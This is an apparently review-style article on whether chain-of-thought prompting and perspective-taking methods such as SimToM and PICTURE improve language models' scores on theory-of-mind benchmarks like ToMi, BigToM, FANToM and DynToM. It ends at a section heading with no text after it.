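# Chain-of-thought prompting and theory-of-mind inference in large language models

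## Theory-of-mind tests and the kinds of written steps

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires, intentions and emotions to others and to reason from them. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word) to write out reasoning before it answers. Since 2023 researchers have combined the two by giving a model a short story about people, having it write about what those people saw or believe, and checking whether its answers improve. The answers sometimes improve a great deal, but they can also get worse. The written steps vary a lot between experiments, which makes it hard to tell what causes any improvement.

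The term "theory of mind" comes from work on chimpanzees. Premack and Woodruff (1978) called the ability to infer mental states a "theory" because these states cannot be observed directly and can be used to predict what others will do. Theory of mind covers more than belief. According to the theory-of-mind entry in the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, preschool children in North America and Europe usually come to understand, in this order, that people can want different things, believe different things, be ignorant of something, believe something false, and feel one emotion while showing another. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) surveyed research on language models in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* and found that it focuses heavily on belief.

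### The false-belief test

The standard test of belief is a story about an object that moves while its owner is away:

1. Ana puts her keys in the drawer.
2. Ana leaves the kitchen.
3. Ben moves the keys from the drawer to the basket.
4. Ana comes back to the kitchen.

Suppose Ana leaves her keys in a drawer and Ben moves them without her seeing. A question about where she will look for them is a false-belief question, because her belief no longer matches the facts. She will look in the drawer. Asking "Where does Ana think the keys are?" calls for an explicit inference, a statement of her belief, while asking where she will look calls for an applied inference, a prediction that rests on the belief without naming it. Models can do better at one than at the other, and *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) studies this gap.

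Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the test for children in 1983. Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues simplified it in 1985 for children with autism, and their characters, Sally and Anne, gave the usual version its name. Most three-year-olds say where the object really is, while children from about four say where the owner left it. Tests on this pattern were still standard for language models in July 2026, according to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026).

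Bloom and German (2000) point out that the task requires a child to follow two characters, realise that the owner could not have seen the move, and remember both where the object was and where it is now. A child can fail at any of these and still understand that beliefs can be false. Experimenters therefore often add questions about memory and reality, as in the version that *Fairness Norms and Theory of Mind in an Ultimatum Game* describes. A language model might usefully write down these same points before it answers.

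A false-belief question also needs a true-belief control, in which Ana stays in the kitchen and watches Ben move the keys, so the right answer is the basket. Without this control, a model that always names the object's first location would get a perfect score. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020), in *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart*, discuss a subtler shortcut, which is to assume that anyone who has missed part of the events will act mistakenly. To detect this shortcut, the control should have Ana leave the room and return before Ben touches the keys. Children between four and seven fail many true-belief controls. Across seven experiments, Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür found that some changes to the task eliminated these failures, and they concluded that the children were confused by the oddness of such a trivial question. That explanation may or may not apply to a language model. *Brain in a Vat* (2023)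 gives a matched pair of stories as an example of ChatGPT failing, but ChatGPT answers the false-belief question correctly, so the failure is in its answer to the control.

In *Think Twice*, Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) note that a solver can also take the opposite shortcut and pass true-belief questions by reporting where things really are, without considering what anyone believes. A good score is therefore meaningful evidence of theory of mind only if it covers both true-belief and false-belief questions.

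A second-order question asks what one person thinks another believes. Suppose that Ana, on her way out, looks through the window and sees Ben move the keys, but Ben does not notice her. Ben thinks Ana will look in the drawer, because he doesn't know that she saw him. Children learn to answer such questions one to three years later than first-order ones. A child who wrongly answers "the basket" may be giving either the keys' real location or the place where Ana will actually look. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, separated these errors by adding a third location, where a parent moves the object again while both children in the story are away. Among 72 children aged five and six, 65% of the wrong answers used first-order reasoning, giving the actual belief of the character in Ana's role, and 29% gave the object's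 real location.

### Asking a model for its reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting was originally few-shot. The prompt contains some solved examples, each with its reasoning written out before its answer, followed by the new question. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote eight such examples for school maths problems. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, these examples more than doubled the scores of the largest models tested.

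Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting needs no examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" after the question, then fed the model's response back with a second prompt asking for the final answer. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, but fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. A story about Ana's keys looks more like common sense than arithmetic, so the gains in maths are not reliable evidence that the method helps with theory of mind.

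In *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey (2023) tried both forms on stories about beliefs. Their few-shot prompt opened with two solved stories. In one, Anne leaves lasagne in a blue dish, and Ian eats it and refills the dish with spaghetti. The solution explains that Anne doesn't know this "because she was not there". In the other, some girls sleep through a power cut that melts their ice cream. Both are false-belief stories, so a model could infer from them either a general way of reasoning about what people know or the much simpler rule that people who were absent are wrong.

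### One story, four formats

An intermediate step is any text that stands between the story and the answer. Here are four for the story of the keys. A plain instruction to think step by step tends to produce free reasoning:

> Ana put the keys in the drawer and left. Ben moved them to the basket while she was out. She did not see this, so she still thinks they are in the drawer.

A filtered story keeps only what Ana witnessed:

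> Ana puts her keys in the drawer. Ana leaves the kitchen. Ana comes back to the kitchen.

SimToM, a method introduced by Wilf and colleagues, uses two prompts. The model lists the events the character knows about in response to the first, then answers the question from a second prompt that includes only those events.

A belief table tracks Ana's belief after each sentence:

| Sentence | Where Ana believes the keys are |
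|---|---|
| Ana puts her keys in the drawer. | Drawer |
| Ana leaves the kitchen. | Drawer |
| Ben moves the keys to the basket. | Drawer |
| Ana comes back to the kitchen. | Drawer |

And a reminder puts her belief in one sentence:

> Ana believes that her keys are in the drawer.

BigToM, a test set that Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, includes something close to the reminder. Some versions of its stories state the character's initial belief, for example that a barista thinks her jug holds oat milk. A colleague then swaps the milk. In the true-belief version the barista watches the swap, so the stated belief is out of date by the time of the question. A reminder's timing therefore matters as well as its wording. Gandhi and colleagues included the initial belief partly to see whether it would bias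 the answers.

### Content, format and author

The four passages differ in content as well as layout. The reminder states Ana's belief, so a model could get the right answer by copying the reminder's last word. The filtered story doesn't mention belief. Free reasoning explains why Ana is mistaken, but it also repeats the word "basket", which is the wrong answer. If an experiment finds that models answer more accurately with filtered stories than with free reasoning, the gain could come from the new layout or from the missing sentence about Ben.

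Steps differ in content, format and author. The content is the information in the step, such as what Ana saw, what she believes or how she feels. The format is the form that information takes. The author is whoever wrote or checked the step, either the model (a model-generated step) or a person (a human-annotated step, or gold step). Authorship matters mostly because a model may write a false step, whereas people can check a gold step. If content and format stay fixed, the difference in accuracy between using gold steps and using model-generated steps shows how much accuracy the model loses through its own badly written steps.

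Experiments that compare kinds of written steps rarely hold everything else fixed. Compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, SimToM changes what the model writes, replaces the original story, and uses two prompts instead of one. Wilf and colleagues tested the effect of using two prompts by combining both stages into one for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the method worked much less well. Wei and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on maths problems, in which three of them separately wrote reasoning for the same examples and one also wrote a terser version. All the versions beat prompts without reasoning by a wide margin, so no single person's style explained the gain.

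### What "elicits" could mean

Since Wei and colleagues used "elicits" in the title of their chain-of-thought paper, people have used the word loosely to make at least three different claims.

On the release reading, the model already has the ability, but a direct question fails to bring it out. Kojima and colleagues thought their maths results hinted at such "untapped" abilities. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) similarly hypothesises that when a model gets some belief stories wrong, it has what it needs to solve them but does not reliably find the solution.

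On the supply reading, the prompt provides part of the reasoning. A gold reminder clearly does this. SimToM is harder to classify because its first prompt adds no facts about the story but does tell the model which sub-problem to solve, and someone who understood the test chose that sub-problem. SimToM therefore seems to fall somewhere between release and supply, and arguments about whether a prompting method "reveals" theory of mind often depend on how people classify such prompts.

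On the extra-text reading, a written step helps regardless of its content. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each word it produces, so writing any text first gives it more computation before it answers.

There is decent evidence from maths, at least for 2022 models, against the view that extra text alone improves scores. Wei and colleagues found that scores stayed near the baseline when models wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, or gave their reasoning after the answer. Kojima and colleagues found that "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy on one set of maths problems from 17.7% to 78.7%, while "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%. However, the rows of dots were only as long as the equation each problem required, much shorter than a paragraph of reasoning, and none of these problems involved anyone's beliefs.

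For theory of mind, the comparison that would tell the readings apart uses the same stories throughout, with their true-belief controls, and changes only what comes between story and answer. The three readings then predict different things:

| Between story and answer | Release | Supply | Extra text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step the model writes after a plain instruction | Accuracy rises | Little change | Accuracy rises |
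| A correct step written by a person | Rises by about as much | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises |
| Irrelevant text of the same length | Little change | Little change | Accuracy rises |

The baseline is a direct answer without written steps, which is hard to arrange with reasoning models because their developers train them to reason at length before answering. A further condition would use a wrong step, such as "Ana watched Ben move the keys". If the answers switch to the basket, the model is using the content of the step. When the question is what Ana believes, a gold reminder already contains the answer, so a perfect score after it shows little more than an ability to copy. The right interpretation may also differ between types of question, since a model might need only a nudge on first-order questions but real help on second-order ones.

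### The test sets

A score on any of these tests means little unless you know what guessing would earn, which is 50% when there are two options. Models can score well below that. Wilf and colleagues cite a 2023 result in which GPT-3.5-Turbo got 12.5% on BigToM's false-belief questions about actions. A score that low comes from consistently picking the wrong answer rather than from guessing. Refusals also lower scores, and the Llama models that Wilf and colleagues tested often declined to answer.

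Nine test sets come up repeatedly in this field:

- ToMi (2019) has template-written stories of moved objects, with questions about reality, memory, and first- and second-order belief. Chance is 50% in the two-option form that Wilf and colleagues used.
- BigToM (2023) has 5,000 items in which the solver infers a belief from what someone saw, an action from what they saw, or a belief from what they did. Chance is 50%.
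- FANToM (2023) has conversations, with questions about what the participants believe and who knows a given fact. Some answers are lists of names, so no single chance level applies.
- Hi-ToM (2023) has moved-object stories with five questions each, from the object's real location up to fourth-order belief.
- OpenToM (2024), by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *OpenToM*, has 696 stories with 23 questions each, about where characters think an object is, what follows from its being moved, and how they feel about the move. Scores are F1 values, which balance missed answers against false ones and run from 0 to 1. Random guessing gets about 0.49 on whether a character thinks the object has moved and 0.33 on attitudes.
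- ToMBench (2024) has multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, adapted from a range of psychological tests, on emotions, desires and intentions as well as beliefs.
- ToMATO (2025) has conversations between role-playing language models, with questions about what the speakers think, want and feel.
- DynToM (2025) has sequences of connected scenes, with questions about how a person's mental state changes from one to the next.
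- SimpleToM (2024) has very short stories, with questions about whether a person knows some fact, what they will do, and whether their behaviour was reasonable.

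## What a plain instruction to think step by step changes

An instruction such as "Let's think step by step" prompts a model to reason without directing it to consider what anyone saw or believes. The effects on theory-of-mind questions have ranged from large gains to losses, sometimes for the same model on the same test. All the models in the experiments below date from 2024 or earlier, before long reasoning became a standard part of training, so the scores are out of date. The comparisons still show which kinds of question unguided reasoning helps with.

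### Four prompts and sixteen stories

The most encouraging results came early, in 2023, when Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey tested GPT-4 and three older OpenAI models on 16 very short stories, each with a yes-or-no question. In one story, Sarah leaves her shoes under her dress and goes shopping, and her sister borrows them and later puts them under Sarah's bed. The question is whether Sarah assumes her shoes are under her dress. Each model answered every question 20 times with each of four prompts: the question alone, the question plus "Let's think step by step", the question after two worked examples, and the question with both the instruction and the examples.

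| Model | Bare question | Step-by-step instruction | Two worked examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79% | 89% | Slightly above 89% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 50% | 56% | 75% | 91% |
| Davinci-3 | 63% | Some gain | Slightly more | 83% |
| Davinci-2 | 68% | No gain | No gain | No gain |

Several of these figures come from subtracting the reported gains, so they may be off by a point. The 125 people who took the same test averaged 87%. They had 18 seconds to read each story and couldn't look back at it. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey warn against comparing the human and model scores directly.

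The instruction alone raised GPT-4's score by 10 points and GPT-3.5-Turbo's by only 6. GPT-3.5-Turbo needed the worked examples to do well. Its low starting score is a little misleading, because most of its errors were statements that the story didn't give enough information. Part of its 41-point gain may therefore come from committing to an answer more often. The scoring could also have contributed to the gain. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey marked the responses by hand and accepted some that gave the right reasoning as one of several possibilities, and a longer response has more chances to include it.

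Davinci-2 was the only one of the four models that OpenAI had not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey suggest that this training may allow a model to benefit from such prompts, but that's a guess, because only one model in the comparison lacked it.

### What the worked examples may have taught

Both worked examples end with the answer "No", but half of the 16 questions have the answer "Yes", so copying that answer would score only 50%. The rule that absent people are always wrong would also fail. In one story, Nathan moves Susie's car into the garage at night to make room for his minivan. The question is whether Susie sees the minivan in the driveway when she wakes up, and the correct answer is "Yes". Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey cite stories like this one as evidence that the models weren't merely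 copying the reasoning in the examples.

A model could still score 100% with a different shortcut, though, by contradicting the facts of the story whenever the question contains a word like "believe" and going along with them otherwise. Ten of the questions ask what someone thinks, believes, assumes or expects, and in all ten the belief is false, so the test has no true-belief controls. The other six ask what someone sees, finds, discovers or knows, and there the facts give the answer. GPT-4 may well have been doing something better than this shortcut, but its perfect score can't show that.

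Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey also tried worked examples unrelated to beliefs. They tested these on the stories that the models had failed without help, four for GPT-4 and six for Davinci-3. Some examples were about outdated maps and satellite photographs, and others were about everyday consequences, such as whether a woman will have her lunch after her roommate takes it by mistake. Accuracy rose with every type of example. They concluded that worked examples prompt a general habit of reasoning in steps, which fits the release reading that the model already has the ability.

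This is decent evidence against pure copying, but it rests on a handful of stories. The photograph examples are closer to false belief than they look, since a photograph taken before a volcanic eruption preserves an outdated state of the world, just as Ana's belief about her keys does. The lunch example is harder to attribute to copying.

Gandhi and colleagues' comparison on BigToM is more informative because they tested a worked example both with and without its reasoning. The example was a false-belief story in which monkeys tear a fisherman's net while he is away. The table shows how often models correctly predicted what a character would do in stories that don't state the character's initial belief. A model gets credit only if it answers both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly, so guessing would score about 25%.

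| Model | Bare question | Step-by-step instruction | One example, answer only | One example with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 45% | 10% | 49% | 10% |
| Davinci-3 | 25% | 21% | 56% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 17% | 10% | 55% | 69% |
| Claude 1.3 | 27% | 41% | 88% | 97% |
| Claude 2 | 34% | 49% | 83% | 95% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 87% | 98% | 100% |

A solved example without reasoning helped all six models more than the instruction to reason did. GPT-4's score rose from 79% to 98% after it saw one solved story, so most of its errors when given only the question probably came more from how it interpreted the task than from a lack of step-by-step reasoning. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey did not test examples without reasoning, so some of the gain they attribute to reasoning might have come from the solved stories alone.

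Gandhi and colleagues say that an example with reasoning consistently improves performance, but LLaMA-65B and Davinci-3 are clear exceptions here. LLaMA's sharp drop may be partly a formatting problem. With the step-by-step instruction, it got 31% on the true-belief versions and 19% on the false-belief versions. A fixed preference for one answer would raise one score and lower the other, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer.

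Gandhi and colleagues are cautious even when the example with reasoning did help, because a model can solve most of BigToM by imitating the example's reasoning. They make a similar objection to Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey's test, whose questions all require much the same reasoning.

### Gains and losses by type of question

Without examples, the effect of the instruction depends heavily on the type of question. On BigToM, GPT-4 scored 97% with the bare question and 98% with reasoning when it had to infer a belief from what someone saw. When it had to infer the belief from someone's action, it scored 40% with the bare question and 38% with reasoning. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 18% to 9% on these backward questions. People also found them hard, scoring 82% on the true-belief versions and 72% on the false-belief ones.

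The conversations in *FANToM* are closer to ordinary life. Characters chat about pets or retirement, someone leaves to get a coffee, and the others go on talking. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) asked models what the absent person would believe about the part they missed, and who in the conversation knew a particular fact. They used the plain "let's think step by step" prompt.

When told to think step by step, GPT-4 improved most at listing everyone who knew a stated fact, from 36.4% to 63.6%. On a harder version, in which it had to work out the fact before listing who knew it, its score rose from 37.8% to 51.1%. It improved less at choosing between two descriptions of the absent person's belief, from 73.3% to 80.6%, and its score for stating that belief in its own words hardly changed. GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse at listing who knew a stated fact, falling from 43.9% to 36.1%.

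Kim and colleagues also examined the errors in these lists. With reasoning, models less often included people who had missed the information, but most models more often left out people who had heard it. So reasoning partly made models more inclined to conclude that a character doesn't know something. On a test made up of false-belief questions, this tendency would look like better theory of mind. FANToM's belief questions are vulnerable to this problem because the right answer always reflects the absent person's limited knowledge. The list questions are better evidence because a model gets no credit if it leaves anyone out or includes anyone wrongly.

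Thinking step by step did not bring GPT-4 near human consistency. Kim and colleagues measured how often it correctly answered every type of question about the same piece of information, excluding the free-form type. Step-by-step reasoning raised this from 12.3% to 26.6%, compared with 87.5% for people. When they repeated the test in October 2023 on nominally the same version of GPT-4, four months of unannounced changes to the model had lowered the score with reasoning to 14.8%, a drop nearly as large as the original gain.

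In *HI-TOM*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that step-by-step prompting gave most models little or no benefit on the Hi-ToM test, although the test should suit it. The stories have five characters who enter and leave rooms, move objects and tell lies, and the questions involve up to four nested beliefs. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, which still used the test in October 2026, puts chance at about 6.7%, since each question has 15 options. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 rose only from 58.1% to 59.9%, Claude-instant gained less than a point and Guanaco, an open model, lost two, while GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 27.5% to 35.5%. In stories where characters lied, every model except GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse with reasoning, some slightly and some clearly. He and colleagues suggest that a lie can mislead one step and later steps build on the error.

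Hi-ToM's small effects are weak evidence against chain-of-thought prompting, because in the sample prompt they print, He and colleagues tell the model to think step by step but also to give its answer before its explanation. A model that follows these instructions answers before it writes any reasoning. Wei and colleagues found that reasoning placed after the answer did little for maths scores, so its small effect here is unsurprising. The explanation about lies also fails if the steps come last. GPT-3.5-Turbo's gain remains unexplained, unless the model reasoned before answering despite the prompt.

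The explanations still show what models leave out when they aren't told what to reason about. He et al. read 300 of them and often found that a model had skipped some of the nested beliefs. For example, when asked where Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is, GPT-4 named the place where Jack had last seen it. GPT-4 gave the same answer to first-order and second-order questions about the same story 72.4% of the time, although the correct answers were the same only 30.9% of the time.

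OpenToM has the sharpest split within a single test. In one of its stories Sam loves a rubber duck, and Amy, who wrongly thinks he hates it, moves it to her backpack while he secretly watches. Xu and colleagues asked whether each character thinks the object is still in its original place, where exactly they think it is, how easily they think they can get at it, and how the watching character feels about the move. These are GPT-4-Turbo's F1 scores:

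| Question | Bare question | Step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Does the character think it has moved? | 0.643 | 0.942 |
| The same, second order | 0.442 | 0.828 |
| Where exactly does the character think it is? | 0.507 | 0.450 |
| The same, second order | 0.269 | 0.187 |
| What follows from the move? | 0.658 | 0.835 |
| How does the watching character feel? | 0.544 | 0.580 |

The fall on exact locations is odd because anyone who can say where a character thinks the duck is must also know whether the character thinks it has moved, and the model became far better at the latter. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mixtral, an open model, showed the same pattern of gains and losses, so it isn't specific to GPT-4-Turbo. The scoring may partly explain the fall, since an exact-location answer has to match one of many possible labels, but that would need checking against the responses.

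*ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on a wide range of theory-of-mind tasks and found that even GPT-4 scored more than 10 points below people.

### One scene and several scenes

Most of these stories test a model on a mental state at a single moment, while DynToM also tests it on how mental states change. To build DynToM, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (*Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind*, 2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to write 1,100 social situations, each with two characters and five connected scenes, and had people check them for coherence and realism. Some questions are about what a character believes, feels, intends or does in one scene. Others are about whether one of these changed between scenes, why it changed, or how it developed across all five. The wrong options come from the same story, such as a belief the character held in a different scene, so a model can't find the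 answer just by spotting familiar words.

People averaged 77.7%, and GPT-4o, the best of the ten models, averaged 64.0%. The entire gap comes from questions about change. Averaged over the four kinds of state, GPT-4o scored 89% on one-scene questions, compared with 82% for people. On questions about change, it scored 49%, compared with 77% for people.

Step-by-step prompting made almost no difference on average. The ten models together went from 33.0% to 32.8%, and the result is just as flat for each kind of question:

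| Mental state | One scene, bare question | One scene, step by step | Change, bare question | Change, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 41.7% | 41.4% | 25.8% | 25.4% |
| Emotion | 54.7% | 53.2% | 25.8% | 26.3% |
| Intention | 45.0% | 45.3% | 24.0% | 23.8% |
| Action | 51.3% | 49.4% | 23.0% | 23.3% |

The effect varied by model. Six models improved, by up to 2.8 points, and four got worse. Mixtral lost 6.1 points, which turned a small average gain among the other nine into a small loss overall. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 61.1%.

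Xiao and colleagues think that breaking a problem into steps helps weaker models but hinders stronger ones. In the responses they examined, models often analysed each scene at length but failed to compare the scenes.

This explanation is hard to accept because GPT-4o lost about 4 points on one-scene questions, which need no comparison, but only about 2 on questions about change. Model size doesn't predict the effect well either. Qwen2-72B, the third-best model, gained the most, while Mistral-7B, one of the weakest, lost slightly.

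Shortening the story improved accuracy much more than asking for reasoning did. Xiao and colleagues extended some stories to seven scenes and found that GPT-4o correctly answered 26% of the questions about changes between the third and fourth scenes. When they cut everything after the fourth scene, its accuracy rose to 47%. The deleted scenes were irrelevant to the questions, so at least some of the difficulty lay in finding the relevant part of the story.

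### Does the pattern match mathematics?

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) suggests a reason for such mixed results. It analyses earlier papers and tests 14 models on 20 datasets, and reports that chain-of-thought prompting helps a lot with maths and logic but much less with other tasks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, reasoning made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Much of the benefit came from models carrying out symbolic steps more accurately, and a program built to solve such problems did even better.

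Tracking beliefs in a simple story is a lot like symbolic work. To find out where Ana thinks her keys are, a program only has to record where they were whenever she was in the room, and He and colleagues used such a program to produce the answers for Hi-ToM. That kind of record wouldn't show how Sam feels about Amy taking his duck. If this difference explains the results, reasoning should help with questions that depend only on who was present for what, but do little for other questions.

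The second half of that prediction holds up well. The GPT-4 models gained little or nothing on BigToM's backward questions, OpenToM's questions about feelings, and DynToM. The evidence for the first half is mixed. Reasoning helped a lot with FANToM's lists of who knows what and with OpenToM's questions about whether an object has moved, but scores fell on OpenToM's exact-location questions, which are just as mechanical. Scores on Hi-ToM, the most mechanical test, barely changed, although its answer-first prompt may be the reason.

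A large gain seems possible, but not guaranteed, when a question resembles symbolic work. This hypothesis was fitted to scores that were already known, and the tests differ in many ways besides how mechanical they are. A fairer test would present the same events as a bare list of movements and as a natural conversation, with the same questions after each.

OpenToM's questions about feelings also show a kind of error that more careful execution wouldn't fix. Sam knows what he likes and what Amy did, but not how the narrator describes her personality. GPT-4-Turbo seems to have relied on that description anyway. In more than 95% of the stories where it mistook a positive attitude for a negative one, the character who moved the object had an inconsiderate or negativistic personality. This was true with every prompt Xu and colleagues tried, including the instruction to think step by step.

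## Steps that take one person's point of view

A plain instruction to think step by step includes no warning against using information the character lacks, such as the narrator's description of Amy in the story about Sam's duck. Two methods are meant to prevent this mistake by having the model take the character's point of view before it answers. SimToM removes the events the character doesn't know about. Shoes-of-Others prefilling leaves the story intact and supplies the first sentence of the model's reply.

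### How SimToM works

Wilf and colleagues based SimToM on simulation theory, which holds that people understand others by first imagining themselves in the other person's position and then working out what they would think there. SimToM has one prompt for each stage, each sent as a separate call to the model.

The first call contains the story and the character's name, but not the question. For ToMi's stories, it also includes three rules for which events to keep: characters know about everything they do, they know about everything that happens in a room while they are in it, and they don't know about anything that happens there after they leave. For BigToM, GPT models are prompted to check whether the character notices the unexpected event in the last sentence. If so, the model copies the whole story; otherwise, it drops everything from the unexpected event onwards.

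The second call contains this edited story, a line such as "You are Ana", and the question. If the filter worked, the story no longer includes Ben moving the keys, although the basket is still one of the answer options.

### Gains on false beliefs, losses on true ones

In 2023 Wilf and colleagues compared SimToM with step-by-step prompting on four models. Chance is 50% throughout.

| Test and model | False belief, step by step | False belief, SimToM | True belief, step by step | True belief, SimToM |
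|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM, Llama 2 7B | 31.5% | 70.5% | 65.8% | 44.0% |
| BigToM, Llama 2 13B | 52.3% | 61.8% | 59.8% | 54.3% |
| BigToM, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.3% | 70.5% | 95.5% | 92.8% |
| BigToM, GPT-4 | 93.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 98.0% |
| ToMi, Llama 2 7B | 24.0% | 40.0% | 58.8% | 46.5% |
| ToMi, Llama 2 13B | 16.5% | 35.5% | 63.5% | 72.0% |
| ToMi, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.0% | 81.0% | 77.5% | 51.0% |
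| ToMi, GPT-4 | 74.3% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 81.8% |

SimToM's 47-point gain for GPT-3.5-Turbo on ToMi's false-belief questions is measured against step-by-step prompting, which had made the model much worse than it was when answering directly. Direct answers scored 67.3%, so SimToM's gain over them was about 14 points. The model also fell to chance on the true-belief questions. Its average score over both kinds of question rose from 56% to 66%. Llama 2 7B shows a similar pattern on BigToM, gaining 39 points on false-belief questions and losing 22 on true-belief ones. The filter seems to have made these models more likely to treat the character as mistaken, whether or not she was. GPT-4's result on ToMi is the most convincing success because both of its scores rose a lot.

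Much of SimToM's advantage on ToMi may come from the three rules rather than the filter. When Wilf and colleagues added the rules to ordinary step-by-step prompting, GPT-3.5-Turbo's false-belief score rose from 34.0% to 78.8%, about two points below SimToM's. They conclude that the rules don't inflate SimToM's results relative to the baselines. This conclusion is fair for direct answers, which the rules improved by only four points, but clearly wrong for step-by-step reasoning. SimToM still led by 72.8% to 66.6% over all ToMi questions, but about two thirds of that lead came from questions about memory and reality, which don't involve anyone's beliefs.

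### Better filters, including human ones

Wilf and colleagues also varied the method itself, again with GPT-3.5-Turbo. These are its false-belief scores:

| Version | ToMi | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| SimToM | 81.0% | 70.5% |
| Both stages in one prompt | 58.8% | 50.8% |
| Two calls, with free reasoning in place of the filter | 31.8% | 37.3% |
| SimToM with worked examples of filtering | 85.5% | 90.5% |
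| Filtering by people | 96.0% | 96.0% |

Making two calls is clearly not enough alone. The one-prompt result is harder to interpret because the full story stays in the prompt, so the drop could come from the missing second call or from the hidden event being visible again.

Four paid annotators did the filtering for the last row. They saw the story and the character's name but not the question, and could delete sentences but not add any. The model's scores of 96% suggest that most of SimToM's errors on false beliefs came from bad filtering. However, the model scored only 82% over all ToMi questions. If it answered every memory and reality question correctly, as it did with its own filter, it got only about 59% of the true-belief questions right, so even accurate filtering apparently left many errors there.

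### Newer models and filtering errors

Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, reran SimToM on several newer models, the most recent from 2025. The table shows how many points higher or lower SimToM scored than step-by-step prompting, over all the questions they used from each test.

| Model | BigToM | ToMi | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | +5.6 | +7.4 | −9.1 |
| GPT-4o | −2.0 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
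| Llama 3.1 8B | −11.4 | +12.5 | +4.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.3 | +5.6 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −16.9 | +11.8 | +11.9 |

GPT-4o, the strongest of the five models, barely changed. Llama 3.1's overall score on BigToM fell because, as before, the model improved on false-belief questions but got worse on true-belief ones. Its false-belief score rose from 61.8% to 73.9%, but half of the questions are true-belief ones, so its score on those must have fallen from about 86% to 51%.

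GPT-3.5-Turbo's drop on FANToM's conversations probably has a different cause. Its false-belief score fell from 49.1% to 27.0% with SimToM, but rose to 52.8% when Jeon and Lee let it reason step by step after filtering. The model seems to have needed some reasoning before its answer, even with a shorter text.

They also read the filtered stories that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote for 50 false-belief questions from ToMi. The model kept an event the character didn't know about in 18% of the stories and deleted one the character did know about in 30%. In one story, Liam is in the yard, where there is a radish in a crate. He leaves, and Owen moves the radish to a bottle. The model rightly deleted the move, but also deleted the sentence that placed the radish in the crate. The filtered story then had no evidence for either option, and the model answered "bottle".

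The model made the opposite error on a BigToM example. A baker called Amaury doesn't notice his assistant replacing a jar of raisins with sultanas. The model kept the swap but deleted the sentence saying he hadn't noticed it. This is arguably worse than not filtering the story, since the edited version suggests that Amaury knows about the sultanas.

A deleted fact is hard to recover because the second call doesn't include the original story. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* uses an adapted SimToM that keeps the story beside the model's notes on each person's perspective and tells the model to use only the notes. This makes deletions less harmful, but the prompt then also contains events the person doesn't know about, so results for this version don't show how a model performs when those events are removed.

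### Writing down what a character doesn't know

Jeon and Lee's method, PICTURE, asks the model which events the character does and doesn't know about, then tells it to think step by step with the whole story still visible. A second call extracts the answer from this reasoning. Across all questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo with PICTURE scored 88.7% on BigToM, 77.5% on ToMi and 65.0% on FANToM, compared with 81.5%, 72.6% and 49.9% with SimToM.

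They then added a filter after the reasoning, and the scores fell to 86.0%, 73.3% and 53.4%. This is better evidence against filtering than the comparison with SimToM, because both versions start with the same reasoning. The evidence is still imperfect, because the filter removes the model's own reasoning as well as the events.

Wilf and colleagues' one-prompt version also kept the story in view, but it did badly, probably because it asked for a list of events the character knew about, so the model never had to write down what the character had missed. Jeon and Lee tested this idea more directly by inserting a phrase such as "Liam does not know that" before each event the character hadn't perceived. False-belief scores rose substantially, and true-belief scores didn't fall. Because the experimenters supplied the correct information, this result shows that models can use such statements but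 not that they can produce them.

One check on PICTURE's wording gives reason for caution about false-belief scores. On ToMi, it replaced the question about the character's knowledge with an instruction to completely ignore what the character thinks. GPT-3.5-Turbo still got 76.7% on false-belief questions, compared with 57.8% when the replacement was "It's a beautiful day." Over all questions, though, the two replacements scored almost the same, 71.3% and 70.7%. Merely mentioning the character's thoughts seems to make the model more likely to assume the character is mistaken, without making it more accurate overall.

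### Shoes-of-Others prefilling

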